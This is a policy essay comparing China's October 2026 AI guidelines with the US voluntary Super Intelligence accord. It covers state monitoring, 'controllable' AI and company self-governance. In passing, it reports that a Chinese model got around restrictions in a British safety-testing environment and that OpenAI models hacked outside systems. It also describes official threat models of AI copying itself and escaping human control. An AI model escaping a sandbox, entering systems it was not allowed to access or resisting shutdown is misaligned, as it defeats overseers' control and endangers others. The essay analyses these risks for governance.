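# How the United States and China Govern the Risks of Advanced AI After China's October 2026 Guidelines

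## What China issued in October 2026 and how it came to be compared with US policy

On 9 October 2026, the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China (CPC) and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly published the Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces (*中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见*). The document, referred to here as the October guidelines, is a plan for the economy. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, began using the phrase "new quality productive forces" in 2023 for growth driven by technology and rising productivity. One of the plan's measures is a promise to keep artificial intelligence "safe, reliable and controllable".

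Ten days earlier, President Trump and six American AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which the companies regulate themselves. On 12 October, the Chinese-language service of Voice of America (VOA), the US government's international broadcaster, published an explainer on the two countries' different approaches to regulating AI.

Both governments are dealing with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models raise many worries, from fraud to lost jobs, but the gravest is severe risk, the risk of mass harm. Such harm could come from misuse, such as using a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological or chemical weapon. It could also come from loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

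### An economic plan addressed to officials

The October guidelines have seven parts. The first part gives general requirements, the middle parts set out 19 numbered measures in five areas, and the last part deals with implementation.

| Area | Items | Main subjects | Mentions of AI by name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science and technology | 1–5 | Basic research, core technologies, national laboratories, company research, moving results into production | One sentence, on using AI to change how research is done (item 5) |
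| Joining science to industry | 6–10 | Upgrading old industries, building new ones, the digital economy, "AI Plus" | All of item 10 |
| Ways of developing | 11–13 | Green industry, carbon markets, energy | None |
| Institutions | 14–17 | Research reform, market supervision, finance, foreign cooperation | One short sentence (item 15) |
| Talent | 18–19 | Universities, vocational training, how employers assess researchers | None |

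An "opinion" (*yijian*) of this kind is an instruction from the top of the Party and the government to the bodies below them. The closing part of this one requires action from "all regions and all relevant departments" and from leading officials at every level. It assigns planning, coordination and evaluation to the office of the Party's central commission on the economy and to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. Major matters go up to the Central Committee and the State Council.

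The guidelines lack much of what a statute would need. They do not define an AI provider or set a date on which a duty begins, and they include no fine for an unsafe model and no procedure for taking one off the market. A company cannot violate item 10 because that item places no duty on companies. China's binding rules for public AI services are in separate regulations.

Chinese officials are expected to act on the guidelines. In an interview published by the state news agency Xinhua as *国家发展改革委有关负责人就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026), an NDRC official told regions and departments to treat carrying them out as a "major political task". According to Zhu's report for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, *全面实施“人工智能+”！这份关于新质生产力的《意见》印发* (2026), the official also said to combine the work with the new five-year plan, the reforms that the Party's leadership adopted at its third plenum, and a Party study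 campaign on what counts as a proper achievement for an official. During that campaign, officials must also correct copycat industrial projects. These measures can influence officials' careers and budgets. The guidelines affect companies indirectly, when a ministry drafts a regulation or a city decides which projects to fund.

### Where AI appears in the plan

Item 10 is headed "Fully implement the 'AI Plus' action". AI Plus is the government's programme for putting AI to use across the economy. The first three of the item's four sentences are about growth. In the first, the CPC Central Committee and State Council call for AI to transform traditional industries, and for faster use of it in connected electric cars, AI phones and computers, and humanoid robots. In the second, they call for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, and for more computing power, algorithms and data.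 In the third, they call for national pilot bases where industries can try out AI applications, and for a vigorous push for AI in every industry.

Safety appears in the fourth, which calls for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. The sentence is 28 characters long in Chinese, in a document of several thousand. It doesn't specify what the systems should monitor, what level of risk should trigger a warning, or who should respond in an emergency. The word for "safe", *anquan*, also means "secure", so the goal covers accidents, cybersecurity and national security.

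In item 7, the leadership wants to promote drones and other low-altitude aviation, along with commercial spaceflight, "on the premise of ensuring safety". At least grammatically, this makes safety a condition for going ahead. Item 10 lists safety as one more thing to build, alongside the pilot bases and computing power. Chinese policy prose is formulaic, so its grammar should not be given too much weight, but nothing in item 10 requires the monitoring systems to be in place before AI spreads.

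The other passage on governing AI, in item 15 on market supervision, is even shorter. It is an instruction to strengthen governance in AI, biology and other fields. The next sentence is a request for regulators to supervise jointly across departments, rely more on data, and make fewer on-site inspections. That request covers markets in general, so it is not a decision to regulate AI developers lightly, but it is hard to reconcile with a description of the guidelines as a regulatory clampdown.

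The sternest language comes at the end and concerns money. The leadership warns officials against pursuing size and novelty for their own sake, inflating bubbles, and letting old industries decline before new ones can replace them. It also forbids them to misuse policy in the name of new quality productive forces. Officials whose rash or blind investments cause major losses will be held strictly to account, but those who let a dangerous AI system into use face no comparable threat.

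### The planning agency's commentary

The interview with the NDRC official is the closest thing to an authoritative reading of the guidelines. The longer version, Beijing News' *国家发展改革委有关负责同志就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026), includes a question about why the plan puts such emphasis on AI Plus, which is missing from Xinhua's shorter version.

The official gave three reasons. First, AI is the strategic technology of the current industrial revolution, and whether China can seize that revolution depends on it. Second, AI underpins the modern industrial system that the Party wants, since it creates new products and can upgrade old factories. Third, turning AI breakthroughs into large-scale commercial use is long and complicated work that involves technology, applications, safety, and inputs such as computing power and data.

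Under the last of these, the official said that China must speed up the drafting and improvement of laws, regulations, policies, standards for use and ethical guidelines, and repeated the closing sentence of item 10. This is the best evidence for how the October guidelines relate to law. The official treated the legal framework as unfinished work and the guidelines as the instruction to proceed with it. The official did not say what any new rule would require of a developer, or when.

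The same answer uses "controllable" (*kekong*) in more than one sense. The official called for basic software and hardware that are *zizhu kekong* (independently controllable), a stock phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. A few lines later, *kekong* describes AI that stays safe. In Chinese policy, the word covers AI that remains under human direction and, in practice, state direction. A Chinese official could call a model uncontrollable because people cannot switch it off or because it runs on American chips, while an English reader is likely to think of the first reason.

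Elsewhere in the interview, according to Beijing News, the official described development and security as two wings of one body and said China can neglect neither. The hazards the official then listed were technology ethics, data security and industrial risks, and did not include weapons or loss of control. The list was open-ended, and a system for "emergency response" could be designed to cover those two dangers, but neither the guidelines nor the interview commits anyone to prepare for severe risk in particular.

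Xinhua's omission of the AI question means little, because the agency also trimmed other answers and the cut removed both the case for AI growth and the remarks on AI law. The omission does suggest that the editors did not consider AI the document's main news, since they kept the questions on energy and talent.

### What Voice of America made of it

On 13 October, China Money Network, a subscription site that follows Chinese venture capital, published the opening of the VOA explainer in English as *Divergent Paths* (2026). There, VOA claims that both countries are responding to the risks of increasingly powerful AI systems, but that their regulatory strategies reflect "starkly different political systems and strategic priorities".

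The opening then describes China's October guidelines as emphasising monitoring, warning and emergency response. A further sentence adds that they also aim to spread AI through Chinese industry and speed up breakthroughs in key technologies. This is all accurate, but it reverses the order of the guidelines, where three sentences on growth come before the one on safety, and eighteen other measures surround all four. Someone who knew the guidelines only from this summary would think they were mainly an AI safety policy, when they are an industrial policy that includes one sentence on AI safety.

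The October guidelines suggest that Beijing also wants AI used throughout the economy, and soon, so the contrast in priorities is less sharp than it would be if Beijing had put safety first and Washington growth. The difference in political systems is easier to see. In China the Party and the cabinet instruct the whole state apparatus, while the American accord depends on the consent of the companies that signed it. Comparing two policy documents cannot show whether this difference changes what developers do.

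Earlier writers had drawn the contrast differently from VOA. In August a commentary in Caixin Global (2026), the English edition of a Chinese business magazine, described the US federal government as favoring speed: it puts innovation and global leadership first, keeps federal burdens light and tries to limit regulation by the states. China's existing tools are effective against malicious use and technical failures, but less so against deeper problems such as job losses.

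A month later, *既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路？* (2026), published in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, gave almost the opposite picture. It compared AI to a car. In its comparison, Americans fear that the car is going too fast to steer, whereas the Chinese want to fit good brakes so that it can go faster and more steadily. The two accounts are compatible because they describe different Americans. Caixin Global's commentary was about federal policy, while Lianhe Zaobao's article was about some technology leaders who want the whole field to slow down.

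### Super Intelligence and superintelligence

The English version of VOA's opening refers to "super-intelligence systems, commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI". But researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and most would not apply it to a phone assistant or a factory robot. The Chinese guidelines refer throughout to *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, and do not use the word "superintelligence".

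The phrase likely comes from a change in official US vocabulary. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order, which the White House (2026) published as "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order requires executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other public communications (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Statutes keep the old term. Technology executives signed their separate accord the same day (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), which is how a voluntary agreement about present-day AI came to have "Super Intelligence" in its name.

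As Giella explained, the order applies the term ‘super intelligence’ to whatever US law already counts as artificial intelligence, which means any machine-based system that, for goals set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual surroundings. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump had also given his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on 28 November, and Giella was still giving the existing definition on 6 December.

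Trump said that the word "artificial" suggests something fake, while the technology is real. Chinese state television broadcast his remarks in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), which put the new term in quotation marks and presented it as an American renaming. On 26 September, before there was a written order, China's foreign ministry said that it respected the change and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Two weeks later, the Party and the State Council published their guidelines, which still used the term "artificial intelligence".

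Usage inside the United States is now inconsistent. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy Departments, sometimes on the same page. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models that have reached or are close to superintelligence in the older sense.

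Confusion over what "superintelligence" means affects policy debate. In the week of Giella's article, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would stop companies from building machines that outperform people at nearly everything if the word is used in the research sense, but it would outlaw spam filters if the word is used in the federal sense. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had the research sense in mind when he wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of something a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. The renaming order does not address that fear.

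VOA belongs to the federal government, and its explainer appeared thirteen days after Trump signed the order. A writer who had to use the new term but still wanted readers to understand would write something very like "super-intelligence systems, commonly known as" AI. The order may therefore explain the wording, but this is an inference. VOA published the piece in Chinese, so the English phrase may partly reflect a translator's choice, and the address of VOA's page still contains the words "AI regulation". Whatever its origin, the phrase is not evidence that Beijing had issued rules on superintelligence.

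Party writers do discuss the idea, even though the word is absent from the guidelines. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of the Chinese discussion on the forum LessWrong. However, the article did not call for slowing down, and some may take it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

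### Self-governance and binding rules

Under self-governance, companies set, check and enforce their own safety rules, without legal penalties. A rule is binding if a public authority can punish a company that refuses to follow it or block that company's product. Government involvement alone does not make a rule binding.

In June 2026, for example, Trump issued an order allowing federal agencies to review advanced AI systems for dangers to national security, with a fixed period of 30 days for each review. Participation is voluntary for developers, as an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) explained, so a company that declines breaks no rule.

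By this test, neither document behind the October comparison is a binding rule for developers. The White House accord is self-governance. The October guidelines bind officials, through Party discipline and the chain of command, but leave companies' duties to regulations that already exist or that ministries have yet to write. A regulator could not fine a developer under either document. The provisions that allow fines are in China's AI regulations and the laws of American states.

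## Beijing's case for developing AI under state control

The October guidelines do not explain why AI is allowed to spread before its safety systems are ready, but Xi and his officials had already made the case in speeches and signed articles. Taken together, their argument is roughly that China needs AI for growth and to free itself from foreign technology. They say development and security depend on each other, so the state has to plan them together. They also say AI's risks cut across the whole economy, and only the state can see all of them. They conclude that the state should watch for danger, give warning and respond to emergencies while companies go on deploying AI.

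This is a reconstruction from several statements, and officials defend some of its steps more fully than others.

### Growth and self-reliance

Xi began his *Keynote speech* (2026) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July with the economy. He called AI a new engine of world growth and urged countries to use it to upgrade old industries and build new ones. He said China's core "smart economy" industries were already worth at least 1 trillion yuan (about $139 billion). He then discussed risk, followed by respect for different cultures and cooperation through the United Nations.

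Xi emphasised openness and sharing in his speech to foreign guests. His emphasis was different in April 2025, when, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), he told the Party's Politburo to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on China's own strength and put practical applications first. American restrictions on chip sales help to explain the difference, since China can praise open exchange abroad while preparing at home for suppliers to cut it off.

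State Security Minister Chen Yixin, whose ministry handles espionage and counter-espionage, counts such restrictions among the risks of AI. His article on AI appeared on 13 September in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to a summary on the finance site JRJ, he sees six risks in AI, the fourth being that certain countries use export blacklists, technical controls and closed systems to hold others back.

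### Planning development and security together

The idea that development and security deserve equal weight dates back to at least October 2023, when China put it to other governments in the *Global AI Governance Initiative*.

Zou Xuegeng (2026), a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave a moderate version of Beijing's case in the newspaper Guangming Daily. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and Zou reads its new AI clause as neither shutting the technology out as a danger nor exempting it from regulation. He argued that if the state cared only about development, nothing would restrain people who fake faces and voices, while caring only about security would make it hard to develop useful products such as office assistants. This is sensible, but Zou's examples are fraud and damaged reputations, where a country can survive regulating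 too much or too little.

Chen's version is more forceful. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening of the article, in which Chen calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement. Chen then cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase in hacking. He writes that some countries can now find software flaws in bulk and link them into attacks automatically, which puts China's critical infrastructure at risk.

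If that is right, a China with weak AI would be an easier target. Chen does not say this, but his proposals are consistent with it. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he called for more research on chips and basic software alongside tighter security. Faster development can make China safer from attack, because better models help defenders as well as attackers. This reasoning does not apply to loss of control, since a more capable Chinese model could be harder for Chinese engineers to restrain.

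### What only the state can see

The other risks Chen names are political rumours and propaganda, espionage and data leaks, strain on law and public order, and AI in warfare. No single company or ministry deals with more than a few of these. For example, a bank sees fraud against its own customers, and a developer sees how people use its own model. Somebody has to combine this information, and companies that fear for their reputations may not volunteer what they know.

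According to China Daily, Chen called for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, faster lawmaking and an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. These proposals imply that only the state could do this, though he did not argue the point. The best defence of that premise is probably that only a government can compel everyone to report.

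Requiring reports does not ensure that the state understands a model, though. A national platform might detect a wave of AI-written scams within hours but reveal nothing about an unreleased system in a company's laboratory. Chen's proposal, as reported, covers monitoring risks as they emerge. Inspecting a model before anyone uses it would require separate powers.

Xi gave a similar list in Shanghai: laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in the state-backed newspaper Global Times, notes that the State Council's 2025 policy on AI Plus also grouped monitoring, warning and response together. The safety sentence in the October guidelines therefore repeated an instruction more than a year old. That makes it settled policy, but the leadership passed up a chance to make it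 more specific.

### Why the argument does not lead to a pause

Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. Two days later, in a commentary on the speech, Xinhua's reporters wrote that keeping AI controllable does not mean shackling it, and that governance must advance whenever the technology does. On this view, officials can govern AI while developing it, so a pause would sacrifice speed and is not needed for stability.

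Officials also doubt that anyone could stop AI development. Wu Dong, the CAC's chief engineer, called AI an "irreversible trend" at a conference in November 2025 and said China would keep prioritizing its development through 2030 (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). If the technology is coming anyway, a country that pauses gives up influence over it and has to live with what others build.

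Another reason in Zou's article is that regulators learn from how AI is used. For example, Chinese rules require hidden labels in AI-generated media, but people keep improving the tools that strip them out. Courts must weigh how autonomous a system was when they assign blame, and they can learn how to do this only from a series of actual cases. Zou therefore describes regulation as adjustment with no end point, and rejects the idea that stricter rules are always safer.

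Beijing's case for developing AI includes keeping it under control. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025) described the aim as seizing the opportunities while guarding against "unchecked development".

The argument works best for harms that occur a few at a time. Regulators can study the first hundred cases of voice-cloning fraud and write a better rule before the next thousand. The argument is much weaker if the first serious failure could be irreversible, and the CAC has itself described such a failure. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the idea through two official safety frameworks. The September 2024 framework, drafted under the CAC's guidance, says that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version adds that this could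 follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence.

Monitoring and early warning would help least in that case. They work only if signs of trouble appear early enough to act on, and an emergency team can help only if it can still switch the system off. Chinese officials could reply that pausing development in China would not prevent a sudden advance in California. That may be true, but it does not show that monitoring would be enough.

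### How China received the American warnings

On 8 September the American news site Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. One Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned the same day. The Global Times covered the story on 10 September under a headline about a "doomsday warning". The passage that Cowhig translated reported the story without slant and included the researchers' qualification that they saw no imminent high-level threat.

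The tone changed after 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. He also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's model. He wrote that such measures could slow China enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

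A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The foreign ministry joined the criticism on 14 September, in a response that The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) summarised as an accusation of fearmongering. The ministry's spokesman said that stoking fear, confrontation and cut-throat competition would harm the global governance of AI, according to *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026) from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı.

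These were replies to Amodei's essay, and they mostly did not address the researchers' claim about extinction. The Global Times editorial even argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the danger of losing control of AI. Chen's article came out the day after Amodei's, but it is unlikely to have been a reply, because a minister's signed magazine piece probably takes longer than a day to prepare.

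Chinese experts mostly questioned Amodei's motives. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect his company from fast-improving Chinese open-source models. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei contradicted himself by accepting that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation while asking Washington, in the same essay, to hold China back. Xiang's objection is serious whatever Amodei's motives were. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down.

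Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies gain from making AI look more dangerous than it is, because governments then treat those companies as strategic assets. He also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

Engineers could be harsher than officials. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which spread widely after 13 September. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI cheaply to everyone, and he especially feared a future in which Anthropic controlled it. He wrote that he took no pleasure in the race, but that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. Zhang thinks Chinese technologists who once felt close to their American counterparts now suspect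 them of plain hostility to China. She also thinks Chinese observers often underestimate how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs about AI.

In September, Beijing rejected a slowdown tied to measures for holding China back. Nobody had offered a slowdown without those measures, so it is unknown how Beijing would respond to one. Trump dismissed the calls to slow down on the same day as China's foreign ministry did.

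### Three meanings of "controllable"

Chinese officials often promise "controllable" AI, but the word has several meanings. It can mean that humans control the AI or that the AI doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, and it can also suggest that the AI's output stays politically acceptable. A model could meet any one of these standards and fail the others. One that runs entirely on Chinese chips and never criticises the Party might still resist being switched off.

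| Statement | Main concern | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAC safety frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | AI that copies itself and seeks power | People can stop it |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Self-reliance and national mobilisation | Independent supply chain |
| Justice and internet officials, November 2025 | Legal "red lines" for AI | Unclear |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | People can stop it |
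| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | AI "always under human control" | People can stop it |
| Founder of the chip company Moore Threads, August 2026 | Computing power as the basis of AI | Independent supply chain |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Political rumours, foreign technology curbs | Acceptable output and independent supply chain |

The meaning is clear in some of these cases. In Shanghai, Xi linked "controllable" directly to human control. The CAC and other agencies did something similar in their May guidelines on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They asked developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The founder of Moore Threads was talking about hardware when he told Chen and Gu that AI must rest on "independence and controllability".

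The November 2025 remarks are more ambiguous. According to China Daily (2025), senior officials wanted legal red lines to keep AI developing in a "safe, reliable, and controllable direction", and the vice-minister of justice, Li Mingzheng, said that AI must not deviate from the direction of human civilisational progress. An official could cite Li's statement against either a rogue agent or a subversive chatbot.

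Political control is a real concern for officials, but they rarely use the word *kekong* for it. Chen's list of risks begins with political security. He notes that more than 500 million people in China use AI products, and warns that hostile forces can use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply. He does not use *kekong* in that passage, where he wants to control the people who misuse AI rather than the model itself.

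Xi's speech and the CAC's frameworks plainly concern human control, so a promise of controllable AI is not always a coded reference to censorship. But it is not always evidence of concern about loss of control either. The October guidelines do not settle which meaning of "controllable" officials should put first, and a ministry that spent its whole safety budget on domestic chips could claim to have made AI more controllable.

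### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the same state promotes AI and judges whether it is safe. The CAC oversees AI services and warns about loss of control, while its chief engineer promises to put development first. Officials with adoption targets have a motive to overlook safety problems.

Beijing's defenders can point out that the Ministry of State Security has no such targets and has good reason to warn of dangers. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards also let developers commission outside safety assessments and envisage independent bodies testing open models. These measures are useful, but an optional assessment commissioned by the developer is a weak check on that developer and an even weaker one on the state. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

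Secrecy is a more serious objection. Central monitoring informs the government but not necessarily anyone else, so a failure that regulators know about can stay hidden from the public.

 

Even Liu Shengyu, in an otherwise blunt post, cut short a remark about a communist future because he worried that censors would block it. An engineer who hesitates over such a remark would presumably hesitate longer before publishing an account of a dangerous failure in his own laboratory.

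The best reply is that anyone can download, run and modify China's open-weight models, so outsiders can examine them without Beijing's permission. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the result became public. Foreign researchers can rarely inspect the leading American models so closely. But they cannot see what went wrong during a Chinese model's training, or inside a Chinese hospital that uses it. This reply also weakens the official argument, because no supervision platform in Beijing can monitor or recall a model that people abroad have already downloaded.

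Political control may also crowd out work on severe risk. Chen put political security first, and his six risks do not include AI that escapes human control. Experts who test chatbots for forbidden opinions have less time to test whether those chatbots would help someone with weapons.

Chen runs a security ministry, which partly explains why he wrote about the threats it handles. His second risk, automated hacking of critical infrastructure, is severe by any standard. The CAC has taken up loss of control, and an expert commentary on its website linked the 2025 framework to threats to human survival. Some Chinese testing also covers more than political risks. Chen and Gu mention a study that put 313 high-risk science and technology questions to 38 Chinese and foreign models. These examples show that Beijing is considering severe risks, but they are little guide to its priorities. Those would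 be easier to judge from the number of people and amount of testing time assigned to each danger.

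## Washington's case for letting companies police themselves

Beijing assumes that only the state can see all of AI's risks. The Trump administration puts more trust in the companies that build the models. It argues, roughly, that developers know their own systems best and have good reason to keep them safe, because the public will abandon a company it doesn't trust. In the administration's view, federal rules would be slow and costly by comparison. They would also hold the United States back against China, and the administration considers losing ground to China a danger in its own right.

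Officials have made the case for self-policing only in parts, which appear in a July 2025 strategy, a June 2026 executive order, and remarks by Trump and his advisers when the companies signed the White House accord.

### The 2025 Action Plan

The strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to The Washington Times (2025), it urges the country to innovate faster than its competitors in every field and to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" for the private sector. In an opening statement, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

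David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto czar, pushed hard for this approach, along with policy adviser Sriram Krishnan and science adviser Michael Kratsios. Fortune (2025) connected them with Silicon Valley's "accelerationists", who want companies to develop and deploy AI as fast as possible and think too much caution does more harm than good. Trump said around the plan's release that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. The news site NOTUS concluded from his speech that he wanted to give technology executives a lot of leeway.

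Vice President JD Vance had already made the economic case at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also said to be suspicious when a large, established company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect it from competitors.

Alongside deregulation, the plan includes research into how models work and how to control them, and it assigns a federal testing body to evaluate frontier AI for national security risks. The administration has since continued to hold that the government may study and test models but should not require developers to get permission.

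### What companies know and what they stand to lose

The accord between Trump and the executives begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which carried a report from the Indian news agency ANI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June order gives a reason for this approach. It argues that the private sector leads the world in AI, so the government should be a partner to innovators and not stifle them.

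Developers know their own systems best. They have the model and its training records, and they employ the engineers who can change it. A regulator would have to ask for access and then hire people who could understand what they saw.

But the companies that know an AI system best may still not understand it well. The Action Plan itself acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier AI are poorly understood, and that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Companies also lack some of the knowledge they need to judge danger. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. For example, an engineer may know exactly what a model can explain about a pathogen but not know which step a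 terrorist group has been unable to work out.

To explain why companies would police themselves, Trump told reporters that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". He also expected them to police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly said that safety is how a company earns trust.

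Events at OpenAI that week gave evidence for and against this. The day before the signing, the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press report *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model at all. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) discussed that report alongside the accord. The most likely explanation is that companies act with more restraint to protect their reputations once the public has heard about a problem than while only their staff know.

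Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested. Basu described a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a disaster would cost the world far more than the company is worth, even a careful firm that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing it. Trump's argument is therefore more convincing for embarrassing failures than for severe risks.

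### The price of rules

Officials usually argue in general terms that regulation is costly. In the June fact sheet, the White House contrasts Trump's approach with the "top-down" regulation of the Biden years and complains that different state laws create an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime," but doesn't estimate the cost.

The concern about speed is easier to defend. Developers release new models every few months, so a statute that names a test or a level of computing power could be out of date by the time it takes effect. A company can change its own tests much faster. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but Congress could still require testing and let an agency set the details.

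The administration accepts some regulation. At a summit in New Delhi, Kratsios said he favoured regulating AI sector by sector, according to the government technology site MeriTalk, and the summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". Under a sectoral approach, the agency that oversees medical devices would judge an AI diagnostic tool, and bank regulators would judge an AI that approves loans. This works well for a product with one use but poorly for a general-purpose model that can write both a loan letter and a working cyberattack, because no sector's regulator is responsible for the model as a whole.

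### Leadership as a form of safety

Trump said on 29 September that the AI race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". On this view, American leadership is a safety measure. The June fact sheet describes the administration's one goal as getting "the best and safest tech" into use quickly to defeat threats. Defenders with the best models can find and repair software flaws before an enemy uses them. The accompanying order set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators can work together to find and repair these flaws.

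China's security minister made nearly the same argument for Chinese AI. The argument has the same gap in both countries, because a lead over rivals does little to protect against loss of control at home.

The strength of the argument also depends on the size of the lead. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," Trump said that day. If the lead is large, the United States could spend a few weeks testing each model and still be ahead. Every delay would threaten the lead only if it were narrow. Trump could answer that a country that relaxes quickly loses a big lead, but his own administration invites companies to accept a month of testing, so he would need to explain why that counts as relaxing.

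### What the six companies signed

The accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fills one page, with a second for signatures. Six executives signed it alongside Trump: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Nvidia is mainly a chip company. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, met Trump that day.

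Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits". The table draws on webindia123's account and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

| Layer | What the company promises | What remains undefined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which models count as frontier; which test result should stop training or release |
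| Internal checking team | Empower staff to confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems | The team's budget and independence; whether it can block a release; how soon fixes are due |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Who qualifies, who chooses and pays them, what they may see, how often they report |
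| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the control teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | What makes a director independent; what happens if managers refuse to act |

The accord sets no start date for any of this and no penalty for not doing it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

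Even so, the first layer is more specific than anything about AI safety in China's October guidelines. It names particular dangers, and it applies during training, when a model may already be able to cause harm even though no customer has used it. But it sets no threshold above which a risk is too high for release. If two companies found that their models gave a novice the same amount of help with a chemical weapon, one could cancel its release and the other could go ahead, and both could say they had monitored the risk as promised.

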